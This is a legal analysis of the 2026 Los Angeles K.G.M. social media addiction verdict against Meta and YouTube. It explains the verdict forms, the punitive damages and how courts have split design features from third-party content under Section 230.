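The jurors received two forms with the same seven questions, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* and *Verdict Form — YouTube*. On a third form, the court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* (2026), they set the damages and decided whether the companies' conduct deserved punishment. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Question | Meta | YouTube |
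|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the company negligent in the design or operation of its platform? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Did it know, or should it have known, that foreseeable use by a minor was likely to be dangerous? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would miss the danger? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning? | Yes | Yes |
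| 6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have warned users or explained safe use? | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm? | Yes | Yes |
| A. What are K.G.M.'s damages? | $3 million in all | $3 million in all |
| B. What share of responsibility does the company bear? | 70% | 30% |
| C and D. Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Yes | Yes |

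Questions 1 and 2 cover the claim about design, and Questions 3 to 7 cover the claim about warnings. Either claim was enough for liability. Jurors who thought Instagram was carefully designed would have skipped from Question 1 to Question 3, and Meta could still have lost for failing to warn of a danger.

The forms do not mention infinite scroll, autoplay or any other feature. The instructions quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* allowed jurors to consider only harm from the platforms' own design or operation, but jurors did not have to name the feature they blamed. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes them as deciding whether the companies "knowingly engineered" such features to foster addiction. Question 1 did not require that finding, because a company can be negligent without knowing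 that it is doing harm.

The word "operation" widened the claim. A design-defect case is about how the maker planned the product, but K.G.M.'s jurors could also consider how Meta and YouTube ran their platforms from day to day, including whether they kept young children off them.

The jurors could answer yes to Question 3 if the companies knew, or merely should have known, of the danger. Some reports imply a stricter test. The AP story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, for example, states that the jury determined that the companies "knew" of the danger.

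Product law still shaped the jury's questions. Questions 3 to 7 closely follow CACI No. 1222, California's standard jury instruction on a manufacturer's negligent failure to warn. The main change is in Question 6, which refers to a "platform designer or operator" instead of a manufacturer, distributor or seller. Although Judge Kuhl had refused to call the platforms products, the jurors judged the companies' warnings by nearly the same test they would have applied to a manufacturer's.

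On the third form, the jurors gave a single figure for damages, without dividing it between past and future harm or between the two claims. The form listed only Meta and YouTube, whose shares of responsibility had to total 100%, so the jurors could not assign a share to K.G.M.'s mother, or to Snap and TikTok, which had settled.

### The votes and the difficulty over Google

In a California civil trial, at least nine of the 12 jurors must agree. Daily Journal reported votes of 10–2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on damages and the division of responsibility, which would mean the damages passed with the minimum number of votes. Schulze and Leib (2026), in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*, gave 10–2 for every question, though they seem to mean only those about negligence and warnings.

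The jury received the case on Friday, 13 March, and returned its verdict on the ninth day of deliberations. A week after they began deliberating, the jurors asked Judge Kuhl whether all of them should decide damages or only those who had voted for liability. Under California's standard instructions, all 12 deliberate on every question and a different nine may agree each time, so jurors who voted against liability can still help decide damages.

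On Monday, 23 March, the jurors told Judge Kuhl that they were struggling to agree about one defendant, and she told them to keep trying. According to The Spokesman-Review, the defendant was probably Google, and the jurors appeared to have settled on Meta's liability by the previous Friday and worked on Google's through Tuesday. This fits the arguments at trial, where Google's lawyer, Luis Li, had described YouTube as "a toy that a child liked and then put down". It also fits YouTube's smaller share of the responsibility, although the final vote against it on liability was no closer than the vote against Meta.

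### Malice and punitive damages

A jury cannot award punitive damages for negligence alone. Under section 3294 of the Civil Code, the plaintiff must also prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence. This is a higher standard than the one for negligence, which the plaintiff only has to show is more likely than not.

Huamani and Ortutay described malice as highly egregious conduct. The statute defines it more exactly, as either intent to injure someone or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for the rights or safety of others. A driver who hits a cyclist while glancing at a phone is negligent, but one who drives through a crowded street knowing that the brakes have failed may have acted with malice, even while hoping that nobody gets hurt.

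K.G.M. therefore did not need to prove that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt her. She did need to show more than Question 3 required, because conscious disregard requires that a company knew of the danger, not merely that it should have known. Oppression and fraud also require a guilty state of mind, so the yes answers to Questions C and D mean that at least nine jurors thought each company had acted knowingly.

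When the defendant is a corporation, the conduct that matters under the statute is that of its officers, directors and managing agents, so Mark Zuckerberg's testimony carried more weight than an ordinary employee's. Two jurors told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" because he appeared to change parts of it. In June 2026 Judge Kuhl found ample evidence for the punitive award, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). The Social Media Victims Law Center quotes her as finding that Meta's operation of Instagram involved "a willful and conscious disregard".

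The findings of malice led to a short second phase on the afternoon of 25 March. California allows defendants to keep evidence of their wealth from jurors until this stage, so that it doesn't influence the decision on liability. Judge Kuhl told the jurors that Meta's stockholder equity was about $217 billion and that of Google's parent company was about $415 billion.

Mark Lanier, K.G.M.'s lead lawyer, argued that the companies had knowingly targeted children. He again cited an early YouTube plan, which the company called a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal", to raise viewing to more than a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. Li replied that YouTube had long offered parental controls, limits on notifications and "quiet hours". Paul Schmidt, for Meta, cited testimony that the company was not trying to harm its users. The jurors had already found malice, which conscious disregard can establish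 without an intention to harm, so his argument could only help reduce the damages.

The jurors took about 40 minutes to add $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's $2.1 million share is roughly one dollar for every $100,000 of its equity, and YouTube's $900,000 is roughly one dollar for every $460,000 of its parent company's equity. Two jurors, including the foreperson, said the panel reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn and considering what K.G.M. had been through and what work she can do now. That is a sensible way to measure a loss, but it has little to do with punishing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Each company's punitive damages also equal its compensatory damages, which suggests that the jurors doubled their first figure.

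### What strict liability would have required

K.G.M.'s design claim was harder to prove in negligence than as a product defect. Neither test for a design defect would have required her to prove carelessness. Under the risk-benefit test, Meta and YouTube would also have had to justify their features once she had shown that the features harmed her. In negligence, the burden of proof stayed with her.

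The difference was smaller for warnings, because California's strict liability rule for failure to warn also requires that the risk was known or scientifically knowable at the time. Using that rule would have spared K.G.M. Question 6, on what a reasonable company would have done, but little else. On causation, she would have faced the same questions about whether the platforms or a turbulent home life had made her ill. The companies could also have made the same arguments under Section 230 and the First Amendment. SCOCAblog makes a reasonable case that product law would help people harmed by platforms, but product law would not have removed the companies' main defense in this trial.

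Negligence also had an advantage for K.G.M. She had to prove carelessness, so what the companies knew was relevant from the first day of the trial, and Lanier could build his case on their internal documents. Under strict liability, the companies could have argued that much of this material was irrelevant to whether the design was defective, though she would still have needed it to win punitive damages.

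The extra burden may be easier for later plaintiffs to meet than it was for her, because much of the evidence about what Meta and YouTube knew will be the same in every case. Each plaintiff must still prove that the platforms caused their own injuries.

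## How the court applied Section 230 to each design feature

K.G.M. could prove every element of negligence and still lose if Section 230 applied. Meta and YouTube argued that a feed or a notification harms nobody until it shows a user something, and that other users create what it shows. For each feature, Judge Kuhl asked which duty the plaintiffs accused the company of breaching.

Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn a New York decision that had held an internet company liable as a publisher because it deleted some offensive messages from its boards and left others up. Under that decision, a company that deleted nothing would have been safer, and Congress did not want the law to reward that. Judges, including Judge Kuhl, often call the protection "immunity". In August 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit told Meta in the federal proceeding that Section 230 offers a defense to liability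 but does not spare a company the lawsuit itself, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

### The three-part test

The Ninth Circuit set out the usual test in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009). A company can rely on Section 230 only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Does the company provide or use an interactive computer service?
- Does the claim treat the company as a publisher or speaker?
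- Did somebody else provide the information at issue?

Nobody disputed that Instagram and YouTube are interactive computer services. The parties disagreed about whether the plaintiffs' claims treated the companies as publishers and about whose information had caused the harm.

In *Barnes*, whether Section 230 barred a claim depended on the duty behind it. A woman asked Yahoo to take down fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. Yahoo promised to do it but left the profiles up. Her negligence claim failed because deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, but her claim over the broken promise survived because the duty to keep a promise is separate from publishing.

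Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because a user's post contributed to the harm. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), rapists had used a website to find victims, and the company allegedly knew about it. The Ninth Circuit let one victim sue the company for failing to warn her, even though the men might never have found her without her profile on the site. The company could have warned her without changing or removing anyone's profile. In a later case about short-term rentals in Santa Monica, the same court asked whether the legal duty at issue would force a company to monitor what its users post. If it would, Section 230 probably applies.

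A plaintiff can also overcome a Section 230 defense by showing that the harmful information was the company's own. Roommates.com made subscribers choose answers about their sex, sexual orientation and children from a fixed list, and used those answers to limit the listings they saw. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site from a discrimination claim over that system. Section 230 still protected the site from claims over what subscribers wrote in a box for additional comments.

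### Snapchat's speed filter

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) opened this route for claims about social media design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's real speed on a photo or video, and many users suspected that Snapchat would reward them for a picture taken at 100 miles an hour or more. In May 2017, two boys died in a car crash minutes after one of them had used the filter. Their parents sued Snap for negligent design. A federal trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it.

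The Ninth Circuit held that the parents' claim did not treat Snap as a publisher, because a company that designs a product must avoid creating unreasonable dangers whether or not it also publishes anything. Snap could have met that duty by removing its speed filter, without changing any user's posts. The claim also did not depend on anyone else's information, because Snap had made the filter itself. The court accepted that Snapchat would not exist without users' posts, but it did not think this made every claim against Snap a claim about publishing.

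The reasoning in *Lemmon* fits a speed filter better than a feed. The filter could tempt a boy to drive too fast even if he never looked at another person's pictures, while infinite scroll does nothing without posts to scroll through. To use *Lemmon* against Instagram, the plaintiffs had to argue that endless scrolling harms children regardless of which posts they see.

### The October 2023 ruling

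Judge Kuhl accepted that argument in October 2023, at least as an allegation the plaintiffs could try to prove. She asked whether the duty they relied on came from the companies' role as publishers, and concluded that a duty not to make children compulsive users did not. The plaintiffs were not asking anyone to publish or remove a post.

Her examples came from the Master Complaint. Minors could not turn off TikTok's autoplay, and the plaintiffs claimed it put them into a "flow state", an absorption that makes it hard to stop. The apps sent notifications and emails at night, when children should have been asleep. Snapchat's "streaks", which two friends keep going by messaging each other every day, allegedly made children anxious about missing a day. Filters let children slim their faces and lighten their skin, and some spent hours editing photographs of themselves. She also cited the private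 accounts that children could hide from their parents.

The appearance filters are the closest match to *Lemmon*, because the company supplies the tool and the child uses it on her own photograph. Autoplay and infinite scroll are less similar. Judge Kuhl extended the reasoning to them partly by relying on earlier decisions holding that Section 230 does not block a claim just because the harm would not have happened without third-party content.

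Judge Kuhl also considered the policy goals Congress listed in Section 230, which include giving users more control over what they receive online and helping parents restrict what their children see. A child who has lost control of her use has also lost control of what she receives, so Judge Kuhl thought a duty not to cause addiction was consistent with the law. These goals support her conclusion but could not establish it alone. As she acknowledged, Congress never required companies to maximize users' control. The list also includes keeping the internet free of state and federal regulation, which helps the companies.

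The companies objected that children engage with posts, not with scrolling. Judge Kuhl treated this as a factual dispute. She wrote that a jury might find that the posts had caused the addiction, but on a demurrer she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. She discussed L.J.S., a boy who allegedly used Facebook and Instagram in secret and lost sleep. He was obviously looking at posts, but if Meta had encouraged constant use and made it harder for his parents to supervise him, his claim was about that conduct and not about Meta's choice of what to publish.

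The companies' best precedents involved harm by another user. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin from a dealer he had met through a social networking site whose algorithms recommended groups to users, including some devoted to drugs. In *Doe II v. MySpace* (2009), men sexually assaulted minors they had met through the site. The courts held that Section 230 barred both claims. Judge Kuhl distinguished these cases because the children before her blamed the features themselves, such as endless scrolling, which can keep a child awake even if no other user does anything harmful.

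Judge Kuhl's ruling did not approve every allegation in the Master Complaint. Under California procedure, a demurrer to a claim fails if any version of the claim could succeed. In some passages, the plaintiffs clearly blamed content, including "thinspiration" posts that promote extreme thinness and an advertisement offering a tip to people with anorexia. Judge Kuhl said the companies could challenge passages like these with a motion to strike, which removes only part of a claim.

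### The July 2024 ruling

The companies then filed such a motion against ten groups of allegations, most of them about adults who sexually exploited children. Judge Kuhl's decision for the Los Angeles County Superior Court on 19 July 2024 is the most detailed account of which claims she allowed and which she barred. She found that Section 230 protected several features that were clearly part of the platforms' design, so the decision does not simply allow claims about design and reject claims about content.

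The companies cited *MySpace* to argue that Section 230 protects any choice a company makes in designing a platform. Judge Kuhl rejected this reading as too broad. MySpace had offered its members neutral tools for building and searching profiles, and the harmful information came from the members. The appeals court had not considered a company that supplied harmful information itself.

#### What she barred

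Judge Kuhl called the allegations about child sexual abuse material "exceptionally concerning", but held that Section 230 protected the companies from liability for failing to remove it. Congress left that protection in place when it amended the law in 2018 to address sex trafficking.

Judge Kuhl also applied Section 230's protection to claims over missing or inadequate tools for reporting such material. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had allowed a claim of this kind because a company can receive a report without removing anything. Judge Kuhl agreed that it can, but thought reporting was part of how a company decides what to remove.

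Recommendations were the most important category for cases about addiction. The plaintiffs said TikTok promoted "challenge" videos, including one that encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. They wanted to hold the companies liable for promoting such videos, not for hosting them. But in *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), a case about scam videos on hijacked channels, the California Court of Appeal had held that Section 230 protects recommendations of other people's content.

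Judge Kuhl followed *Wozniak* with evident reluctance, describing the federal judges who disagreed with it as thoughtful and their reasoning as persuasive. The US Supreme Court had agreed to consider the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* but resolved the case on other grounds in 2023. California trial judges must follow the state's Court of Appeal but not the Ninth Circuit, even on federal law, so *Wozniak* carried more weight than *Lemmon*. Judge Kuhl also thought the two cases were different because in *Lemmon* Snap's own filter had encouraged dangerous driving, whereas other users had made the challenge videos.

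The judge held that Section 230 also protected private and disappearing messages. Snapchat's decision to delete a picture after a few seconds is a publishing decision, like a newspaper's decision about how long to keep an article on its website.

Judge Kuhl ruled that Section 230 barred liability for weak age checks. She considered herself bound by *MySpace*, in which the plaintiffs had lost on the same complaint and on a complaint that minors' profiles were public by default. YouTube's failure to find out that K.G.M. was 6 therefore could not be the basis of its liability, even though it helps explain how she came to use the site so young. Age checks are harder to explain as publishing, because a platform checks a child's age before she sees any post, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had allowed claims over weak checks to proceed.

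The plaintiffs could still use some of the barred facts as background. Private messaging, for example, makes it more dangerous to introduce a child to an adult stranger, so it bears on whether the introduction was careless. Weak age checks help explain why a child might need better parental controls. Judge Kuhl left open whether jurors would need a special instruction about such evidence. Without one, a juror could easily treat a background fact as a reason to find a defendant liable.

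#### What she allowed

Judge Kuhl held that a company can be negligent if its own conduct makes it more likely that someone else will hurt a child. She cited a case in which the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a fatal crash during a contest that had listeners racing through city streets. She then returned to Section 230 and found that three kinds of features fell outside it.

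One feature was location tagging, with which some apps could track a phone and attach the child's location to a post. The companies cited cases against the dating app Grindr and against Google, but other people had supplied the addresses in those cases. A former boyfriend gave Grindr the victim's address, and fraudulent locksmiths listed the addresses that Google's maps showed. The location on the children's posts came from the company's own tracking. This is very close to *Lemmon*, except that the information was the child's location instead of the driver's speed.

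Judge Kuhl also considered the suggestion of strangers as friends. The plaintiffs claimed that Facebook's "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the improper connections between adults and minors on the site. She reasoned that these children, unlike MySpace's users, had not gone looking for anyone's profile. She also reasoned that by calling a stranger a "friend" or someone the child might know, the company added its own message and made a false profile more convincing.

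Judge Kuhl allowed claims over introducing users to each other but continued to bar claims over recommending their videos, so this is not a general exception for recommendations. Allowing the claims over introductions may still be the most vulnerable part of her ruling, because a suggested profile is also something another user created. *Dyroff*, which she cited in support of *Wozniak*, also protected a site that had recommended groups to its users.

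The last kind of feature was payments and gifts. Snapchat once let users send each other cash, and TikTok lets them send virtual gifts during live broadcasts. Predators allegedly used Snapchat's payments to extort cash from children by threatening to spread sexual abuse images, and TikTok's gifts allegedly made predators more likely to target children. Judge Kuhl did not consider a payment system to be publishing, even when the exploitation that followed happened partly online.

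### Where each feature fell

The table combines the October 2023 and July 2024 rulings.

| Feature | Could support liability | Could not support liability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Compulsive use caused by a feed that never ends | Harm from particular posts in the feed | The scrolling allegedly harms minors whatever they view |
| Autoplay | Compulsive use caused by videos that start by themselves | Harm from what the videos show | A company can change how videos start without removing any |
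| Notifications | Lost sleep and compulsive use caused by alerts, especially at night | Harm from the post or message behind the alert | The company designs and sends the alerts |
| Like counts | Anxiety and compulsive checking caused by a system of rewards | Harm from what other users write | The company designs the rewards |
| Appearance filters | Harm to body image from the company's editing tools | Harm from "thinspiration" posts | The company makes the tools, but users make the posts |
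| Recommendations of posts and videos | Nothing | Choosing or promoting third-party content | *Wozniak* treats this as publishing |
| Viral challenges | Nothing | Hosting or promoting the videos | Users make the videos, and *Wozniak* protects their promotion |
| Contact by strangers | Friend suggestions, location tags, payments and gifts | Private or disappearing messages, weak age checks and public profiles by default | The first group is the company's own speech or tools, while precedent protects the second |

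The entry on like counts is the least certain. In October 2023 Judge Kuhl discussed rewards in general and used Snapchat's streaks as her example. Snapchat invented the streak tally, but likes come from other users, so the companies could argue that likes are third-party content. The plaintiffs could answer that they objected to how an app counts, displays and times likes, not to any one person's approval.

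Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court never produced a similar list for K.G.M.'s case. Google asked her to rule separately on autoplay, likes, comments, feeds and age restrictions, but she replied in November 2025 that California procedure does not allow summary judgment on part of a claim. The jurors therefore had to apply the distinction themselves.

### What the jurors heard

Courthouse News' *Landmark social media addiction trial heads to jury* reported that, by the end of the trial, Judge Kuhl had classed the online bullying K.G.M. suffered as third-party content, for which the companies were not liable. They could be liable for notifications, likes, infinite scroll, autoplay, filters and "their algorithms". The last item is too broad, because the companies could be liable for an algorithm that decides when to send a notification but not for one that decides which video to recommend.

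The jury instruction, as quoted by AEI, ruled out liability for "[a]llowing any third-party content to appear" on a platform and for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. Jurors could hold a company liable only for harm from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform.

Judge Kuhl had used almost the same words in her September 2025 ruling on expert witnesses, which *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* quoted. According to the *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025), the companies had complained that the experts failed to "disaggregate" the effects of content from those of design. The instruction gave jurors the task of separating those effects.

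Lanier's closing argument for K.G.M. focused largely on features the jury could consider. He said that notifications and likes had kept her awake and made her anxious about her friendships, and that beauty filters had made her feel overweight and ugly. Li, representing YouTube, said that K.G.M.'s use of the platform had peaked when she was 8 and had declined by the time YouTube introduced many of its features, including autoplay.

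The jurors found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. Clay Calvert writes in the AEI article that they found third-party content was not what harmed her, but the verdict forms did not include that question. A harm can have several substantial factors, so jurors could have believed that bullying also hurt her, as long as they did not hold the companies liable for it. Jurors also did not have to name a feature, so the forms do not show whether any of them relied on something the instruction had excluded. In June 2026, Judge Kuhl again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense, Insurance Journal reported.

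### A recommended video at midnight

Suppose YouTube sends a 13-year-old girl a notification at 11:40 p.m. She picks up her phone and watches a short clip. When it ends at midnight, autoplay starts a video about extreme dieting that YouTube's algorithm selected for her. She keeps watching until two in the morning. After several weeks of this, she is exhausted and has started skipping meals.

Under Judge Kuhl's instruction, a juror could count the notification against YouTube because YouTube chose to send it late at night. The juror could also count the fact that the next video started automatically. But YouTube would not be liable for hosting the dieting video or recommending it to the girl.

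The lost sleep is the easier harm to assess. The juror could imagine the same night with a harmless video instead of the one about dieting. If the girl would still have stayed up until two, the content made little difference, and the notification and autoplay look more important. The juror could then imagine that YouTube had waited for her to press play. Autoplay contributed to her exhaustion if she would have put the phone down, but not if she would have pressed play every time.

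The skipped meals are harder to judge because the Master Complaint attributed eating disorders both to the hours that girls spend on the platforms and to posts that encourage them to be thin. The juror could count the skipped meals if the evidence showed that long hours of use had caused them, but not if the advice in the video had.

In practice, the effects of autoplay and the recommendation algorithm may be impossible to separate. The girl probably stayed awake both because autoplay kept going and because the algorithm was good at predicting what she wanted to see. The juror could not blame YouTube for the recommendations, but YouTube could still be liable for her lost sleep if autoplay was a substantial factor in it.

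## Where other courts draw the line between design and content

A plaintiff could base a claim on YouTube's autoplay before Judge Kuhl's jury in Los Angeles, but not in the federal court in Oakland, where Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held in November 2023 that Section 230 protects autoplay and endless feeds. The two judges relied on many of the same Ninth Circuit decisions. Appeals courts elsewhere have also divided, so Meta and YouTube can cite legal authority to argue that K.G.M.'s jurors considered features they should have ignored.

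### The federal ruling of November 2023

In an order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately under Section 230, as she did for the product question. She asked whether a company could fix the defect without changing how it publishes other people's content.

Section 230 did not bar claims over most of what she went on to analyze as possible product defects: weak age checks and parental controls, a lack of tools for users to limit their own time, obstacles to deleting an account, appearance filters, unlabeled edited images and poor reporting tools. It also did not bar claims that the companies timed and clustered notifications about their own content, such as Snapchat's awards, to increase addictive use.

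She found that Section 230 did bar claims that the companies:

- set no default limits on the length and frequency of sessions
- did not block use at certain times, such as school hours or late at night
- gave feeds no beginning or end, and played videos automatically
- used algorithms to promote addictive engagement
- timed and clustered notifications about other users' content
- published minors' locations
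- recommended minors' accounts to adult strangers
- offered short or disappearing posts and private messages

K.G.M.'s jurors could therefore consider at least three features that the federal plaintiffs could not base a design claim on: infinite scroll, autoplay, and notifications about what other users had posted or liked. The judges' rulings on algorithms were more alike, because Judge Kuhl also told her jurors not to hold the companies liable for recommending third-party content.

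Judge Gonzalez Rogers objected to claims over endless feeds because a feed that ends, like an app that closes at midnight, would force the company to publish less. An optional timer lets users choose to see less without limiting what the company publishes. But a feed could also pause after 50 posts and continue when the user taps a button. Every post would still be available, so fixing an endless feed may not have to reduce what Instagram publishes.

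The order is inconsistent about default time limits. Judge Gonzalez Rogers listed them among the barred claims but later analyzed them as a possible product defect. She treated them as barred in her 2026 ruling in a school district's case.

In a more ambitious argument, the plaintiffs said TikTok's algorithm relied less on what a video was about than on how long a user watched, so its purpose was to prolong use rather than to select information. They called this "automated attention farming". Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that Section 230 does not depend on a publisher's motive. Otherwise, any website that made money by holding its users' interest would lose protection. That is a good answer to an argument about motive, but it doesn't show that every technique for holding attention is publishing.

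Judge Gonzalez Rogers was more receptive than Judge Kuhl to claims about age checks because she read the *MySpace* decision more narrowly, as barring only a claim that the company should have used age checks to keep children off the site. A company that knows a user is 10 could instead notify the child's parents without changing what it publishes.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers was stricter about location tags and friend suggestions. The federal plaintiffs had not responded to the precedents the companies cited on location, the Grindr and Google cases that Judge Kuhl later distinguished. They also did not dispute that a user's profile is third-party content, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers treated suggesting a profile as publishing it. She contrasted this with a case against Omegle, which paired strangers at random for conversation. Omegle had matched a child with an adult before either had written anything,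 so there was no content yet to publish.

The Oakland judge's main exception was for failure-to-warn claims, which she allowed to continue for all of the alleged defects, including those that could not support a design claim. The companies had not briefed the point, but she also reasoned that they could warn users about an endless feed without changing it. K.G.M.'s jury answered separate questions about warnings, so even a court that followed the Oakland ruling on infinite scroll would not necessarily reject K.G.M.'s whole case.

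### The Breathitt school district

On 9 February 2026, the day K.G.M.'s trial opened, Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied her distinction to evidence for the first time in a school district's case. Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, had sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube for negligence and public nuisance. Her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) let both claims go to trial, but the case later settled.

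She had already narrowed what the districts could argue. In the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, she called Section 230 and the First Amendment "a fairly significant limitation" on their theories. Breathitt therefore relied on claims about age checks, parental controls, screen-time limits, and obstacles to closing an account. It had to show that these defects, not the endless feed, were a substantial factor in its students' compulsive use.

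Meta itself projected that more than 99% of teenagers on Instagram would not use its optional time limit. Breathitt also had evidence that Meta had declined to launch a limit that was on by default because it feared losing growth and engagement. Judge Gonzalez Rogers counted both facts toward the claim that Meta had failed to help users limit their time. Yet she had also said the plaintiffs could not demand a default limit. If Breathitt could ask only for an optional timer, Meta could reply that almost nobody would have used it.

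Her treatment of age checks also changed. In 2023 she had distinguished *MySpace* because a company could use a child's age to alert parents. In Breathitt's case, she reasoned that proper age controls would have kept children under 13 off the platforms. That explains more naturally how an age check prevents addiction, but it is very close to the claim she had said *MySpace* barred.

The companies argued that Breathitt's evidence mixed permitted features with protected ones. Its teachers estimated how much time they lost to "social media" without dividing that time between weak parental controls and infinite scroll. Breathitt valued the lost time of teachers and other staff at $2.2 million to $3 million. Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Breathitt did not have to separate the damage by feature, because Kentucky law, like California's, required only that the companies' negligence be a substantial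 factor in the harm. She could exclude evidence about protected features if it was likely to confuse or prejudice jurors, but the presence of such evidence did not defeat the case.

The line between design and content also helped Breathitt meet the deadline for suing. The companies argued that the district had known of its injury for too long. It had installed a filter to block social media in 2016, and its superintendent said that from 2017 he spent about a fifth of his working time on social media problems. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that dealing with what students posted did not mean the superintendent understood the technical features at issue.

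In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl tried to keep design and content strictly apart. Swift and Hughes (2026), in *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials*, described her approach during the first week of K.G.M.'s trial as "an impermeable wall" and contrasted it with the Santa Fe judge's. The two trials, which ended a day apart, therefore did not apply the same rule about what jurors may hear.

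### Appeals over recommended content

The appeals courts disagree most openly about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her 10-year-old daughter died attempting the "blackout challenge", a choking challenge like the one in the Master Complaint. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to the girl. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Section 230 did not protect that recommendation.

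The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year about whether the First Amendment protects how platforms select and arrange posts. According to the Mass Law Blog, the court concluded from that reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, so it did not apply. The court suggested that TikTok might have had a better defense if the girl had searched for the video herself.

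Under *Anderson*, jurors could have considered whether YouTube's recommendations harmed K.G.M., as well as how the next video started. Recommendations were the one major feature that Judge Kuhl's instruction excluded. An obvious objection to *Anderson* is that choosing what to print is part of publishing, as when a newspaper editor selects readers' letters, and Section 230 protects online companies from liability as publishers of other people's words.

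The decision also has a drawback for plaintiffs, because a company that loses Section 230 immunity because its recommendations are its own speech can then claim First Amendment protection for them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, but adds that a federal judge's order of 5 August 2026 casts doubt on whether courts will accept it.

In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product. The plaintiff, whose father was a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, argued that the algorithm had radicalized the gunman by showing him racist material. The court explained that she could not prove the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it "prioritizes the dissemination of one type of content over another", a passage the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial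 Court later quoted in *Commonwealth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026).

Meta can cite *M.P.* to show that calling an algorithm a product does not avoid Section 230. K.G.M. can answer that her claim, unlike the one in *M.P.*, does not depend on what the posts or videos contained. The plaintiff in *M.P.* needed the racist posts on Facebook to explain the Charleston murders, but a child can lose sleep over an endless feed even if it shows only gardening videos.

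*Patterson v. Meta* (2025) is harder for K.G.M. to distinguish because the plaintiffs alleged addiction as well as radicalization. They were survivors of a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 and relatives of people killed in it. They sued Meta, Snap, Google, Discord, Reddit, Amazon and others, and a trial judge allowed the case to continue. On 25 July 2025, the Fourth Department of New York's Appellate Division, a mid-level appeals court, reversed that decision by three votes to two.

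The majority held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment defeated the claims, according to Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. If recommendations are other people's content, Section 230 protects the company that publishes them, and if they are the company's own speech, the First Amendment does. On this view, the plaintiffs would have lost even under *Anderson*. Insurance Journal's *New York Court Blocks Suit Against Social Media Giants* (2025) reports the majority's warning that allowing the suit would "result in the end of the Internet as we know it".

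The majority also thought nobody could reasonably conclude that addictive features, regardless of content, had caused a man to commit mass murder. This reasoning does little to weaken K.G.M.'s case, because her injuries included anxiety and depression, which compulsive use could plausibly cause without any message urging her to do anything. The majority's broad view of algorithms as publishing tools is more useful to Meta and YouTube.

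The plaintiffs appealed *Patterson* to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, where it was still pending when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on 31 July 2026. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes the issue as whether Section 230 protects a platform's use of recommendation algorithms. A decision on that question might offer little guidance on features such as infinite scroll, which can operate without recommendations.

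### Massachusetts and the Ninth Circuit in 2026

The decision most helpful to K.G.M. came from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court on 10 April 2026, 16 days after her verdict. The court unanimously allowed the state's attorney general to pursue a lawsuit against Meta over Instagram. It was the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars claims that a company knowingly addicted young users, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026).

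The complaint targeted frequent notifications, infinite scroll and autoplay, disappearing posts, and unpredictable rewards. Instagram allegedly turned on about 40 types of notification by default. It also allegedly delayed showing new posts after a user swiped, to heighten anticipation as a slot machine does.

Meta argued that "publisher" in Section 230 has its everyday meaning, so the law protects decisions about how, when and to whom a company publishes. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court saw some sense in this but preferred the word's meaning in the older law of defamation. Under that law, a newspaper that printed a libel was liable because it had distributed the statement and because the statement was harmful. The court therefore held that a claim treats Meta as a publisher only if it concerns the distribution of information and would make Meta liable for the content of that information.

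The justices found support in the history of Section 230, because both cases that had worried Congress concerned users' defamatory statements. The attorney general's claim was about exploiting children's difficulty in stopping their use of the platform, regardless of what the posts said. The court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, at least on the facts alleged.

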